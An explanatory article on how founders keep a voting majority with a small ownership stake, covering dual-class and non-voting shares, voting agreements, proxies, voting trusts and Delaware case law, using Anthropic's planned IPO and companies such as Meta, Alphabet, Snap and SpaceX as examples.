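# Founders' voting control at an IPO: how a small ownership stake can carry a majority of the votes

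## Ownership, votes and control of a company

Founder voting control is an arrangement that lets a company's founders decide its shareholder votes while owning only a small part of the company. They can do this through shares with extra votes, contracts to vote together, or a special share whose votes always make up a set percentage of the total. The arrangement matters most once a company sells shares to the public, because many outsiders then supply money to a business they cannot control. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, filed in October 2026 to go public under a structure in which a single founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no claim on the company's money. Like most large American public companies, Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware company law sets most of the relevant rules.

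### What a share carries

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and it normally carries both economic rights and voting rights. Economic rights are the holder's claim on the company's money: dividends when the company pays out profit, part of the price when someone buys the whole company, and the value of the share itself. When a company dissolves, it pays its creditors first, under the Delaware Code's *Payment and distribution to claimants and stockholders* (2025), and the shareholders divide what remains. Voting rights let the holder vote on electing directors and on a short list of major changes.

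By default, each share in a company carries one vote, so a fund with a million shares outvotes 900,000 people who hold one each. Open Casebook's *Shareholder Voting* contrasts "shareholder democracy" with political democracy on this point. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* allows a company's charter, its founding document, to set a different number of votes per share, and the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* allows a company to issue classes of shares with full, limited or no voting powers.

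A company can separate financial rights from voting rights by issuing different classes of shares. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry both. Class N shares, mostly for business partners, carry the same financial rights but no votes except where the law requires them. The founders' Class F share carries votes but no financial rights.

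### Shareholders, directors and executives

Owning shares in a company does not give anyone the right to run it. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the company or directs the people who do. Shareholders do not run the business, according to Open Casebook, a site of free law textbooks. They choose the board and vote on the few changes that would alter the company itself.

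Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting. Holders of a majority of the votes can also remove a director between meetings, with or without cause, subject to some exceptions. If the charter gives one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause. A company may also stagger its board by dividing the directors into up to three groups and electing one group each year. Shareholders can then remove directors only for cause, unless the charter says otherwise. Someone who buys a majority of the votes in a company with three equal groups may therefore have to win elections at two annual meetings, a year apart, to gain most of the seats.

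A merger agreement needs approval first from the board and then from holders of a majority of all the outstanding voting shares, under the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*. A sale of substantially all the company's assets also needs a shareholder vote, under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*. Charter amendments follow the same order as mergers. Open Casebook points out that shareholders cannot start an amendment themselves and the board generally needs their approval to complete one, so either side can block a change.

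Most other decisions stay with the board or the people it appoints. The board sets strategy, approves large spending, declares dividends, issues new shares up to the number the charter allows, and usually picks the chief executive officer (CEO). The CEO and the other executives decide whom to hire, what to charge and, in an AI company, which model to train next and when to release it.

Holders of a majority of the votes can therefore influence daily decisions only through the board. If holders of 60% of the votes want to stop a product launch, they cannot order the CEO to stop it, but they can elect directors who share their view, and those directors can instruct the CEO or hire another one. Regardless of who elected them, directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, according to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide. Many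 founders can influence daily decisions more directly because they are already executives and directors. For them, a voting majority mainly serves to stop other people from electing a board that would fire them.

### The charter, the prospectus and the IPO

A company comes into existence when its organisers file its charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, with the state, as the Delaware Code's *Formation* provides. The charter sets out the classes of shares and the votes attached to each. A share has extra votes only if the charter, or a board resolution made under it, grants them.

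An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, normally together with a listing on a stock exchange. In the United States, the company first files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets. The main part of that filing is the prospectus, which describes the business, the shares on offer, the risks and who will control the company. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June 2026, which it said gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review. It filed the public version on October 26, with the price still blank.

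The charter binds shareholders, and the prospectus describes its terms before they buy. The SEC's review covers disclosure. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that no regulator has approved or disapproved of the securities, and nobody in government decides whether 49.9% of the votes is fair to offer the public. Buyers who dislike the terms pay less or stay away.

### How founders come to own a tenth

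Young companies rarely earn enough to fund their own growth, so they sell new shares to investors in a series of funding rounds. The founders keep their shares, but their percentage of the company falls because the total number of shares grows. This is called dilution. If the new shares make up a fraction *d* of the enlarged total, the founders' new percentage is their old one times (1 − *d*). For example, if founders own 50% and the company issues an investor new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged total, the founders then own 50% × 0.8 = 40%. Issuing new shares to employees dilutes the founders in the same way.

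Take an invented company, Tern, whose three founders begin with ten million shares. Every Tern share is alike and has one vote. (Real venture investors usually get preferred shares with extra protections, which complicates the sums without changing the direction.)

| Stage | New shares for investors | New shares for employees | Total shares | Founders' percentage | Price per share | Value of founders' shares |
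|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | none | none | 10 million | 100% | none yet | unknown |
| Round 1 | 6 million | 4 million | 20 million | 50% | $1 | $10 million |
| Round 2 | 15 million | 5 million | 40 million | 25% | $5 | $50 million |
| Round 3 | 35 million | 5 million | 80 million | 12.5% | $20 | $200 million |
| IPO | 20 million | none | 100 million | 10% | $50 | $500 million |

Tern's founders never sold a share. They raised $6 million, $75 million and $700 million, then $1 billion from the public, and they finish with a tenth of a company worth $5 billion. The last column shows why founders agree to this dilution. If they had wanted cash for themselves, they could also have sold some of their own shares in the IPO, as some of Anthropic's existing holders planned to do. Such a sale lowers only the seller's percentage, and the company gets none of the proceeds.

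The stake held by Tern's founders shrinks faster than most. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the records of startups that use Carta's software to track their shares, puts the median founding team's stake at about 56% after the seed round (usually the first from professional investors), 36% after the next round, Series A, and 16.1% by Series C. Carta's *Only 1 in 5 Founding Teams Own 50 Percent After Series A*, which covers more than 3,500 American startups, puts the median at 10.9% after Series D, the fifth round. Tern's founders reach roughly that level after three rounds and an IPO. Founders of AI startups keep somewhat more than other founders, with 27.3% after Series B compared with 21.8%.

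The percentages in the 2026 report are "fully diluted", meaning that they count shares promised to employees as if those shares already existed. Employees cannot vote the shares they have options on until they buy them, so the founders' percentage of the votes can be higher than their percentage of the ownership. Investors also do not necessarily gain control when the founding team's stake drops below half. After Series A, the median founding team's stake and the employee pool still add up to 50%.

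These qualifications matter less by the time of an IPO. With one vote per share, a founding team that owns 10% of the shares can no longer decide anything by its own votes.

### The wedge, and three degrees of control

The wedge is a holder's percentage of the votes minus their percentage of the economic rights. Tern's founders have 10% of each after the IPO, so their wedge is zero.

Suppose instead that Tern's charter had made the founders' ten million shares super-voting shares, with ten votes each. The founders would cast 100 million votes and everyone else 90 million. The founders' share of the vote would be 100/190, or 52.6%, and the wedge would be 52.6 − 10 = 42.6 percentage points. They would still own 10% of the company, so if it lost $100 million in value, they would bear $10 million of the loss under either charter.

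With 52.6% of the votes, the founders would have majority control. They would win every ordinary shareholder vote however the others voted, and could approve a merger or charter amendment once the board had proposed it. Their control would be limited if the charter required more than a simple majority or if a class of shares had a separate vote. Any share of the votes above half is enough for majority control, which is why even 50.1% is worth writing into a charter.

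A veto is a weaker power because its holder can stop a change but cannot make one. Under the plain version of Tern's charter, a merger needs more than 50 million of the 100 million votes, so a shareholder with exactly 50 million can block any merger but cannot approve one alone. If the charter required two-thirds, just over a third would be enough to block. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, repealing that requirement would also take two-thirds of the votes. The Code also gives a class of shares a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights, so outsiders could not remove the founders' extra votes unless the holders of the ten-vote shares agreed.

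A shareholder with less than half the votes has working control if it usually wins anyway because many other shareholders do not vote. Unless a company's charter or bylaws set another rule, an ordinary resolution needs only a majority of the shares present at the meeting, in person or by proxy, and the candidates for director with the most votes win. Suppose 70 million of Tern's 100 million shares are present and one investor holds 30 million of them. To pass an ordinary resolution, the investor needs more than 35 million votes, which means winning just over 5 million of the other 40 million, or about one in eight. A merger needs a majority of all outstanding shares, so an absent share in effect counts as a vote against, and the same investor needs more than 20 million of those 40 million.

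Delaware law can treat someone with as little as a third of the votes as a controlling stockholder, if those votes and the person's managerial authority together give them power equivalent to a majority's. Tern's founders, with 10% of the shares and one vote per share, have far less than that. To win a vote at the same meeting, they would have to persuade the holders of over 25 million of the 60 million other votes present.

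### Public benefit corporations

Voting control determines who chooses the directors, but their duties are a separate matter, and Anthropic is unusual in this respect too. It is a public benefit corporation, which under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it over the long run. Such a company must report to its shareholders on the benefit at least every two years. The law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider employees or customers only as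 far as this serves the shareholders financially. The article covers a July 2026 ruling on MPower Financing, a lender to international students, whose board had accepted a rescue that could raise two funds' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Directors who sell control of a conventional company must normally seek the best price reasonably available, but the court held that this duty does not apply to directors who are required by statute to balance price against other interests. Public benefit status does not change who elects the directors. The people whom the stated benefit is supposed to help get no vote, and the directors owe them no duty on account of it.

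### When votes and money come apart

In a company with one vote per share, the shareholder with the most votes also has the most money at stake. A wedge between votes and ownership weakens that link, for better or worse. Tern's founders, with their ten-vote shares, could put $100 million of the company's money into a project that every other shareholder thinks hopeless, and their own share of the loss would be $10 million. They could also turn down a high offer from a buyer who would ruin the product, and the shareholders who wanted the cash could not overrule them.

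Anthropic's numbers are close to Tern's. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders has about 240 million shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. On those figures, the seven together own roughly 10%, and the wedge between their share of the votes and their ownership is about 40 points. A separate trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, so the founders' voting majority does not by itself give them control of the board.

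An AI company differs from other companies in who else its decisions can harm. In its filing, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and most of humanity owns no shares in Anthropic. Investors who want their money back may press for a release that a careful developer would delay. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that the public benefit status alone could lead some investors to discount the stock. Founders with a secure majority of the votes can resist pressure from investors. But they can also misjudge the danger, or come to care more about winning, and their majority then protects them from shareholders who see the mistake. The questions are how control by people who own so little of the company affects investors and everyone else, and whether anything besides the founders' own judgment holds them to the company's purpose.

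## Shares that carry several votes each

If Tern gave its founders ten-vote shares, it would be a dual-class company, one with two or more classes of common stock that differ in votes per share. Super-voting shares typically carry ten votes and sometimes twenty, as Fortune (2026) reported when SpaceX was considering a dual-class listing. The classes usually differ only in their votes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has three classes, and their holders have identical rights except in voting, according to its *Prospectus Supplement* (2026). A founder's ten-vote share therefore earns the same dividend as anyone else's share.

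### How small a stake can be

Suppose founders own a fraction *s* of the shares, each with *k* votes, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. For every *ks* votes the founders cast, the others cast 1 − *s*. The founders' share of the vote is then:

*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

The founders have a majority when their votes, *ks*, outnumber the other shareholders' votes, 1 − *s*, which means *s* must be above 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes a share the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1% of the company, and with twenty it is 1/21, or 4.8%. Tern's founders own 10%, so they exceed the ten-vote threshold by less than a percentage point.

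| Founders' stake | Share of votes at ten votes a share | Share of votes at twenty votes a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| 5% | 34.5% | 51.3% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 69.0% |
| 20% | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| 30% | 81.1% | 89.6% |

With ten votes a share, the gap between an owner's stake and their share of the votes is widest at a stake of about 24%, which carries 76% of the votes. Very small stakes gain much less. For a stake *s* to carry a majority, the number of votes per share, *k*, must be above (1 − *s*)/*s*. An owner of 2% therefore needs more than 0.98/0.02 = 49 votes a share.

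The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put the stake of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at about 2%. Share counts published later suggest it is nearer 1.4%, in which case he would need about 70 votes a share to hold a majority alone. The seven co-founders together own roughly 10%, so the usual ten votes a share would have given them a narrow majority at the IPO. But each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company and, at ten votes a share, about 17% of the votes.

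### Why selling or giving away shares costs control

Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each and convert into one-vote Class A shares on the usual terms. The holder can convert a share at any time, and it converts automatically if it is sold or transferred. Class B shares do not trade on an exchange, so a founder who wants to sell in the market can convert them to Class A first. Automatic conversion stops a founder from selling the extra votes along with the share.

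Shares generally keep their extra votes when a founder moves them between entities that he or she controls. According to Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg holds his ten-vote shares through a trust and several companies. He also votes 639,347 Class A shares, which carry one vote each and belong to Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation. He has no financial interest in those shares.

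Tern's founders would lose their majority by selling a tenth of their shares. If they sell one million of their ten million shares at $50 each, they receive $50 million and keep 90 million votes. The buyers' shares now carry one vote each, so everyone else has 91 million votes and the founders' share of the total drops to 49.7%. Giving the same shares to a charity they do not control would have the same effect on their votes.

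If the extra votes had passed to the buyers, the founders' share of the vote would have fallen further, to 90 million of 190 million votes, or 47.4%, and the buyers would have held 10 million. Automatic conversion eliminates nine votes for each share sold, which raises the voting percentage of every shareholder who does not sell.

It also means that a founder's percentage of the votes rises when another holder of super-voting shares sells. The Alphabet director John Doerr holds 22.3 million Class B shares, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), and the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have 52.7% of the votes. If Doerr sold all those shares, the founders' percentage would rise to about 53.5% without their buying anything.

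Issuing new one-vote shares dilutes the founders' voting power too. If Tern issued more than ten million of them, the outsiders would have more votes than the founders' 100 million. A company that pays its staff in stock, or buys other companies with it, could issue that many within a few years. Some charters also end the extra votes on a set date, however many shares the founders still hold.

### Non-voting stock

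A company can slow this erosion by issuing shares with no votes. Suppose Tern issued 100 million non-voting shares to pay for an acquisition. The founders' stake would halve to 5%, but they would still cast 100 million of 190 million votes. The 9.1% threshold applies only if the other shares carry votes. Founders who own non-voting shares can also sell or donate those first without losing votes.

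Alphabet has used this method on a large scale. Its Class C shares have no votes except where the law requires them, and it pays its directors and senior executives in these shares. In April 2026 it had 5,824 million Class A shares, 836 million Class B and 5,456 million Class C, according to its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). Class B therefore carried 58.9% of the votes. If each Class C share had carried one vote, Class B would have had 42.6%.

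When Alphabet raised about $18 billion in a share sale in June 2026, it sold equal numbers of Class A and Class C shares, and Class B's share of the votes fell by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Brin has split gifts the same way. Alphabet's *SEC Form 4* (2026), a disclosure of insiders' transactions, records that he gave away 437,500 shares of each class in February. He lost no votes by giving away the Class C shares, and he still had about 360 million of them.

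Snap, the maker of Snapchat, sells the public only non-voting shares. In its *2025 Annual Report*, Snap says it believes it was the first company to do this on an American exchange, and it warns investors that issuing more of these shares could prolong its founders' control. The arrangement also makes Snap's shares ineligible for FTSE Russell's indexes, because the index provider requires new members to have at least 5% of their votes in public hands.

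Snap's two founders have accepted some limits on their voting control. Snap has agreed with them on a possible future dividend of non-voting shares, which they could sell without losing votes. But under the same agreements, a founder who sells those shares must in some circumstances convert an equal number of voting shares into non-voting ones. A founder whose ten-vote shares fall below 60% of a base amount must convert the rest into one-vote shares.

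Some non-voting shares gain a vote when their owner sells them. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's Class N shares become one-vote Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. In an ordinary dual-class company, this term would only delay the dilution of the founders' voting power, because each such sale gives an outsider a vote. Anthropic's founders keep their majority because their single share carries 50.1% of the votes, however many other shares can vote.

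### How common dual-class companies are

Of the 90 companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 37 (41%) had more than one class of shares, according to the finance professor Jay Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026). Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. From 1980 to 2024, about 10% of all companies that went public had more than one class.

Dual-class IPOs became much more common among technology companies after 2014. From 1980 to 2014, 162 of 2,973 technology IPOs were dual-class, or about 5%. From 2015 to 2025, another 162 of 392 were, or 41%. In the 1990s the structure was more common outside technology, in the kinds of companies that might have a family owner. Figures for single years can mislead because some years had very few listings. In 2022, for example, three of the six technology IPOs were dual-class.

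Ritter counts every company with two or more share classes, whoever holds the votes, so his figures do not show how many founders had a majority. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, an academic survey with its own database, counts listings with unequal voting rights and finds a somewhat smaller rise, from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. It finds that the growth was concentrated among founder-led technology companies backed by venture capital.

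### Four companies and their founders

The latest filings of four large technology companies show how much votes and ownership can differ. The ownership figures for Meta and Snap are the founders' shares of all classes divided by the company's total shares.

| Company | Founders | Share of votes | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | 13.5% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% | roughly 11% |
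| Snap | Evan Spiegel and Robert Murphy | 99.5% | 19.6% |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | over 82% | 48.4%, including unvested shares and options |

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, comes closest to the textbook case. Zuckerberg holds 99.8% of its ten-vote shares, and putting his stake into the formula gives almost exactly his reported share of the vote. He could sell or give away about a third of his shares before his stake fell to the 9.1% threshold.

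In May 2026 Meta's shareholders voted on a proposal against the dual-class structure. The board opposed the proposal, arguing that the structure lets it focus on the long term. The proposal failed with 26.5% of the votes, according to *Meta AGM Results* in the newsletter corpgov. If Zuckerberg voted against it, as the board recommended, more than two-thirds of the other votes cast were in favour.

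Page has 27.4% of Alphabet's votes and Brin has 25.3%, so together they have a majority, but neither has one alone. Brin owns about 5.9% of the company, counting all classes of shares. Page's total is harder to work out because the proxy statement leaves out non-voting shares. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal published by the investor network PRI, puts the pair's combined stake at roughly 11%.

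Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, can outvote his co-founder, Murphy, even though he owns slightly less of the company. Spiegel owns about 9.3% and has 53.1% of the votes. Murphy owns about 10.3% but has 46.4% of the votes because more of his shares are non-voting. The public owns most of the company but cannot vote for directors.

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company controlled by Elon Musk, is also an AI developer. It acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026, and its AI business had revenue of $2.56 billion in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In June it went public by selling about 556 million one-vote shares at $135 each, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The sale was worth about $75 billion. Musk would hold about 82.4% of the vote after the offering, according to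 SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The gap between voting power and ownership is narrower for Musk than for Zuckerberg because Musk owns far more of his company. But his reported stake of 48.4% overstates what he has earned so far. Barchart's *Elon Musk Owns Nearly Half of SpaceX* explains that about a fifth of those shares are restricted, and he becomes their full owner only if SpaceX meets performance and other conditions. Musk said that many of them depend on "extremely crazy good outcomes for SpaceX". He can already vote the restricted shares, so part of his voting power comes from shares he may never fully own.

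If every share carried one vote, Musk would be just short of a majority today, and each large share issue would reduce his portion of the vote further. Because his shares carry extra votes, SpaceX can pay for acquisitions in stock without weakening his control much. SpaceX bought the maker of Cursor, an AI coding tool, for $60 billion, and The Motley Fool's *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026) estimated that the deal would lower his share of the vote by less than a percentage point. SpaceX would have to issue roughly three times as many shares as it has now, all with one vote each, to bring him down to half of the vote.

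SpaceX's ten-vote shares elect a majority of the directors in a separate vote, and Musk held 93.6% of those shares before the offering, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. As long as he holds more than half of that class's votes, he can choose most of the directors, however small his share of the total vote becomes.

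## Voting agreements, proxies and voting trusts

Extra votes give a group of founders control only if the founders vote the same way. Tern's three founders together hold 52.6% of the votes. But if each owns a third of the founders' shares and one sides with the outsiders, the other two have only 35.1%. Larry Page and Sergey Brin likewise need each other's votes to control Alphabet.

A founders' block is a set of votes that several founders must cast as one. They can create it by signing a voting agreement, giving one person an irrevocable proxy, putting their shares in a voting trust, or transferring the shares to a company they own jointly.

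### Voting agreements

In a voting agreement, shareholders keep their shares and promise to vote them in an agreed way. Section 218(c) of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires the parties to put the agreement in writing and sign it. They can fix their votes in advance, agree on them later, or set a procedure, such as a vote within the group or a ruling by an arbitrator.

A party can leave a voting agreement when it expires or when everyone agrees to end it. A party may also be able to leave by selling its shares, if the agreement allows the sale and does not bind the buyer. But each party stays on the company's list of shareholders, so it can still break the agreement by voting differently, and the others then have to go to court to enforce it.

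In *Ringling Bros.-Barnum & Bailey Combined Shows Inc. v. Ringling* (1947), the Delaware Supreme Court considered how far an agreement between shareholders to vote together could be enforced. The circus company had 1,000 shares. Edith Ringling and Aubrey Haley held 315 each, and John Ringling North held the other 370. In 1941 the two women signed a ten-year agreement to consult each other and vote jointly. If they disagreed, Karl Loos, a lawyer who advised them both, would decide for them. Neither could sell her shares without first offering them to the other.

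The agreement let the women elect one extra director to a board of seven. The company used cumulative voting, in which each share carries one vote per seat and a shareholder can divide those votes among just a few candidates. The women had 630 × 7 = 4,410 votes, enough to give five candidates 882 each. North had 370 × 7 = 2,590 votes, or about 863 each for three candidates. The women's fifth candidate would beat North's third by 19 votes. Voting separately, each woman could be sure of electing only two directors.

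Mrs Ringling and Mrs Haley elected five directors a year from 1943 to 1945. In 1946 they agreed that Mrs Ringling would elect herself and her son, and Mrs Haley would elect herself and her husband, but they could not agree on the fifth candidate. Mrs Ringling asked Loos to decide. He told both to vote for a 60-day adjournment and, when the meeting went ahead anyway, to give the fifth seat to a sitting director named Dunn. Mr Haley, who was voting his wife's shares, refused to follow either instruction. He split all her votes between her and himself, so Dunn received only the 441 votes that Mrs Ringling gave him. The chairman declared Dunn elected, but North's side insisted that its third candidate, Griffin, had won. Dunn and Griffin both tried to vote at the directors' meeting that followed.

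Mrs Ringling sued. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, upheld the agreement. It found that the agreement implicitly gave the party who kept to it an irrevocable proxy to cast the other's votes, and it ordered a new election.

The Supreme Court agreed that the promise was binding. It reasoned that shareholders may choose not to vote, or may vote out of self-interest or whim, as long as they breach no duty to fellow shareholders, so they may also promise each other how they will vote. But it found no implied proxy, because each woman had promised to cast her own votes as Loos decided and had not given the other the right to cast them. The court therefore threw out Mrs Haley's votes and let the rest of the election stand.

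| | Mrs Ringling and her son | Mr and Mrs Haley | Dunn | North's candidates | Vacant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If both women had followed Loos | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Votes as actually cast | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| After the Supreme Court's ruling | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The Haleys lost both their seats under the ruling, but Mrs Ringling did not get the result the agreement was meant to secure. North had not signed the agreement, so the court counted all his votes, and he kept his third director.

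The same remedy could make a founders' block lose control. If one of Tern's founders broke the voting agreement and a court threw out that founder's votes, the other two would have 66.7 million votes against the outsiders' 90 million. To keep control, they would need a court order making the third founder vote as promised, or the right to cast those votes themselves.

### Irrevocable proxies

A proxy is authority to vote someone else's shares. The owner keeps the shares and their economic rights. Under section 212 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a proxy lasts three years unless it provides for a longer period, and the owner can normally cancel it.

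A proxy is irrevocable only if it says so and is "coupled with an interest", meaning that the proxy holder has a legally sufficient interest of their own, either in the shares or in the company generally. A lender who has taken the shares as security is a standard example. According to the law firm Morris James, the Court of Chancery held in *Zohar II v. FSAR Holdings* (2017) that a proxy given to one party is revocable if the interest behind it belongs to another. A proxy also becomes revocable when the holder's interest ends.

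An owner who changes sides can do less damage than Mrs Haley did, because the proxy holder can vote the shares at the meeting without first going to court. The terms determine how an owner can leave the arrangement, and selling the shares often ends it.

Mark Zuckerberg relied on irrevocable proxies for his majority before Facebook's IPO in 2012. According to Facebook's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), his own shares, including 120 million that he had an option to buy, carried 28.2% of the votes. Proxies from other shareholders brought him to 56.9%, so about half of his voting power came from shares that other people owned. (The filing lists the proxies as 30.6%, which would make the total too high, because that figure leaves his option shares out of the count.)

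The terms varied by shareholder. Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and its first president, Sean Parker, let Zuckerberg vote their shares on everything. The investment firms DST Global and Mail.ru made exceptions for issues of new shares above 20% of the existing stock and for matters that would harm them disproportionately. They also promised not to nominate rival directors or seek other shareholders' proxies. The venture firm Accel Partners signed similar terms, but these covered only about 10 million of the 201 million shares held by Accel and its partner James Breyer. TechCentral quoted a partner at another venture firm, Menlo Ventures, calling the arrangement "not common at all".

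After the IPO, most of these shares would leave the arrangement if their owners sold them, but up to 232.5 million would stay in it until Zuckerberg's death. Agreements covering about 258 million shares would end if he stopped being actively involved in managing the company. DST and Mail.ru would then have to convert their ten-vote shares into one-vote shares.

The Benton Institute's *Zuckerberg Takes Control, You Get $100* repeated a prediction that Zuckerberg's power would grow as other holders of ten-vote shares sold. Whether it did depended on who sold. Based on pre-IPO figures, his share of the vote would have risen from 56.9% to 59.8% if holders outside the voting agreements had sold 100 million ten-vote shares. It would have fallen to 54.2% if investors whose proxies he held had sold that many and the proxies had no longer covered those shares.

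In 2015 Zuckerberg controlled 55% of the votes, according to Fortune (2015), and a proposal to give every share one vote failed. Today he owns almost all of the ten-vote shares himself and does not need anyone's proxy for a majority.

### Voting trusts

In a voting trust, shareholders transfer legal title to a trustee, who votes the shares, but keep the economic rights. If there are several trustees, the majority decides how to vote unless the agreement sets another rule, and if they split evenly, the votes are divided equally among them. A shareholder who changes sides cannot vote the shares and can leave the trust only as the agreement allows. The agreement can run for any length of time. This is risky if a trustee votes badly, because section 218(a) makes trustees responsible only for their own malfeasance.

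The statute also requires the parties to deliver a copy of the agreement to the company's registered office or main place of business, where any shareholder can read it.

In *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1957), the Delaware Supreme Court considered an agreement that came close to a trust but did not meet that requirement. Six shareholders of the American Independent Oil Company, who held about 54.5% of the shares, made the agreement in 1950. Those who later defended it in court said its purpose was to keep the largest shareholder, Phillips Petroleum, from taking control. The six gave eight agents irrevocable proxies for ten years, along with their signed share certificates. The agents would vote all the shares together as any seven of them chose, and an arbitrator would decide if seven could not agree. The coalition held until December 1954, when two directors representing one of the six, Ashland,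 sided with Phillips in a board vote. Phillips and two other shareholders then sued to have the agreement declared invalid.

The other five members of the coalition argued that the agreement was like the one in the Ringling case. The court disagreed, because the two women in that case had kept their shares and cast their own votes. The oil company's shareholders had separated the votes from the ownership and transferred them to agents for ten years, so none could vote its own shares. The main purpose was voting control, and the court considered these the features of a voting trust, whatever the parties called it. Because the six had not filed a copy of the agreement or transferred the shares on the company's books, the court found that they had created a "secret voting trust" and declared the agreement void.

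The statute no longer limits voting trusts to ten years, as it did in 1957. It also does not invalidate any voting agreement or irrevocable proxy that is "not otherwise illegal". But according to LexPlug's summary of a later case, *Oceanic Exploration Co. v. Grynberg*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that an agreement its parties call a voting trust may fall outside the statute if its substance and purpose are different.

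The oil company's shareholders had also tried to control how their directors voted, but the Court of Chancery had already struck down those terms. *Corporations*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, explains that the terms interfered with the directors' independent judgment and might have let an outsider, or a minority of the board, dictate its decisions. Shareholders can therefore agree on whom to elect, but under that ruling they cannot contract among themselves to control what the directors do afterwards.

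### A jointly owned company

Founders can also transfer their shares to a company they own together, usually a limited liability company (LLC). The LLC's operating agreement, the contract among its members, determines who decides how the shares are voted. This could be a single manager, a majority of the members or some larger fraction.

Facebook's early shareholders included several limited liability companies. Lembas, LLC held about 5.1 million shares, and its managing member, the investor Peter Thiel, decided how to vote them. Another, Accel Investors 2005 L.L.C., had more than one managing member.

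A member who disagrees with the others can argue and vote inside the LLC but has no shares to vote at the company's shareholder meeting. If the LLC's manager ignores the operating agreement, the members can sue the manager. The agreement also sets the terms for leaving. It might let a departing member take shares out, which would shrink the voting block, or require that member to sell their interest to the others, which would keep the block intact. Anthropic's co-founders hold their single voting share through an LLC of this kind, the Founder LLC.

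People can also own shares jointly without setting up a company. If shares are registered in several names and nobody has notified the issuer of another arrangement, section 217 lets the majority of the owners who vote decide for all of them. If they split evenly, each side can vote its proportion of the shares, or the owners can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a tie-breaker.

### Majorities within majorities

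Suppose a group holds 51 of a company's 100 votes and has agreed to cast them as its own majority decides. Members with 26 votes can then decide for the whole company, even if the holders of the other 74 disagree, because the group's other 25 votes must be cast the same way and the 49 outside it are too few to win. In the Ringling case, the court said shareholders may lawfully agree to vote as "a majority of their group" decides.

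At Tern, two of the three founders could use such an agreement to control the three founders' combined 52.6% of the votes while owning 6.7% of the company. Without it, the two would have 35.1% of the votes, and the third founder and the outsiders could outvote them.

If a member of a voting group is itself a group that decides by majority, control can require an even smaller fraction of the votes. Each layer roughly halves the fraction needed, from just over a half to just over a quarter and then just over an eighth. Groups can also count people instead of shares, so in a group of seven, any four members can decide, even if the other three own most of the shares.

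Requiring a larger majority within the group protects its minority but makes deadlock more likely. The oil company's agents needed seven votes out of eight, so any two of them could block a decision and send it towards arbitration. A group without an arbitrator needs another way to settle disagreements, and that method affects who controls the company.

Suppose Tern's founders must vote unanimously or, if they disagree, attend the meeting without voting. Under Delaware's default rules, the outsiders could then choose the directors, but they could not pass an ordinary resolution, because their 90 million votes are less than half of the 190 million present. If the founders could instead vote as they liked after a disagreement, any one of them could end the block vote by objecting.

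A group that controls a company together may also owe duties to the other shareholders, just as a single controlling stockholder would.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, co-founded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. In 2025 The Information reported that the terms of a planned $2 billion investment in the company gave her one more board vote than all the other directors combined. With four other directors, for example, she would have five of the nine votes. Palazzolo, in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*, wrote that this amounted to a veto over accepting a takeover offer, firing executives and setting their pay.

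After the oil company ruling, shareholders could not safely get this result by signing a contract that required directors to vote a certain way. But Delaware law allows a company's charter to give one director more votes than the others.

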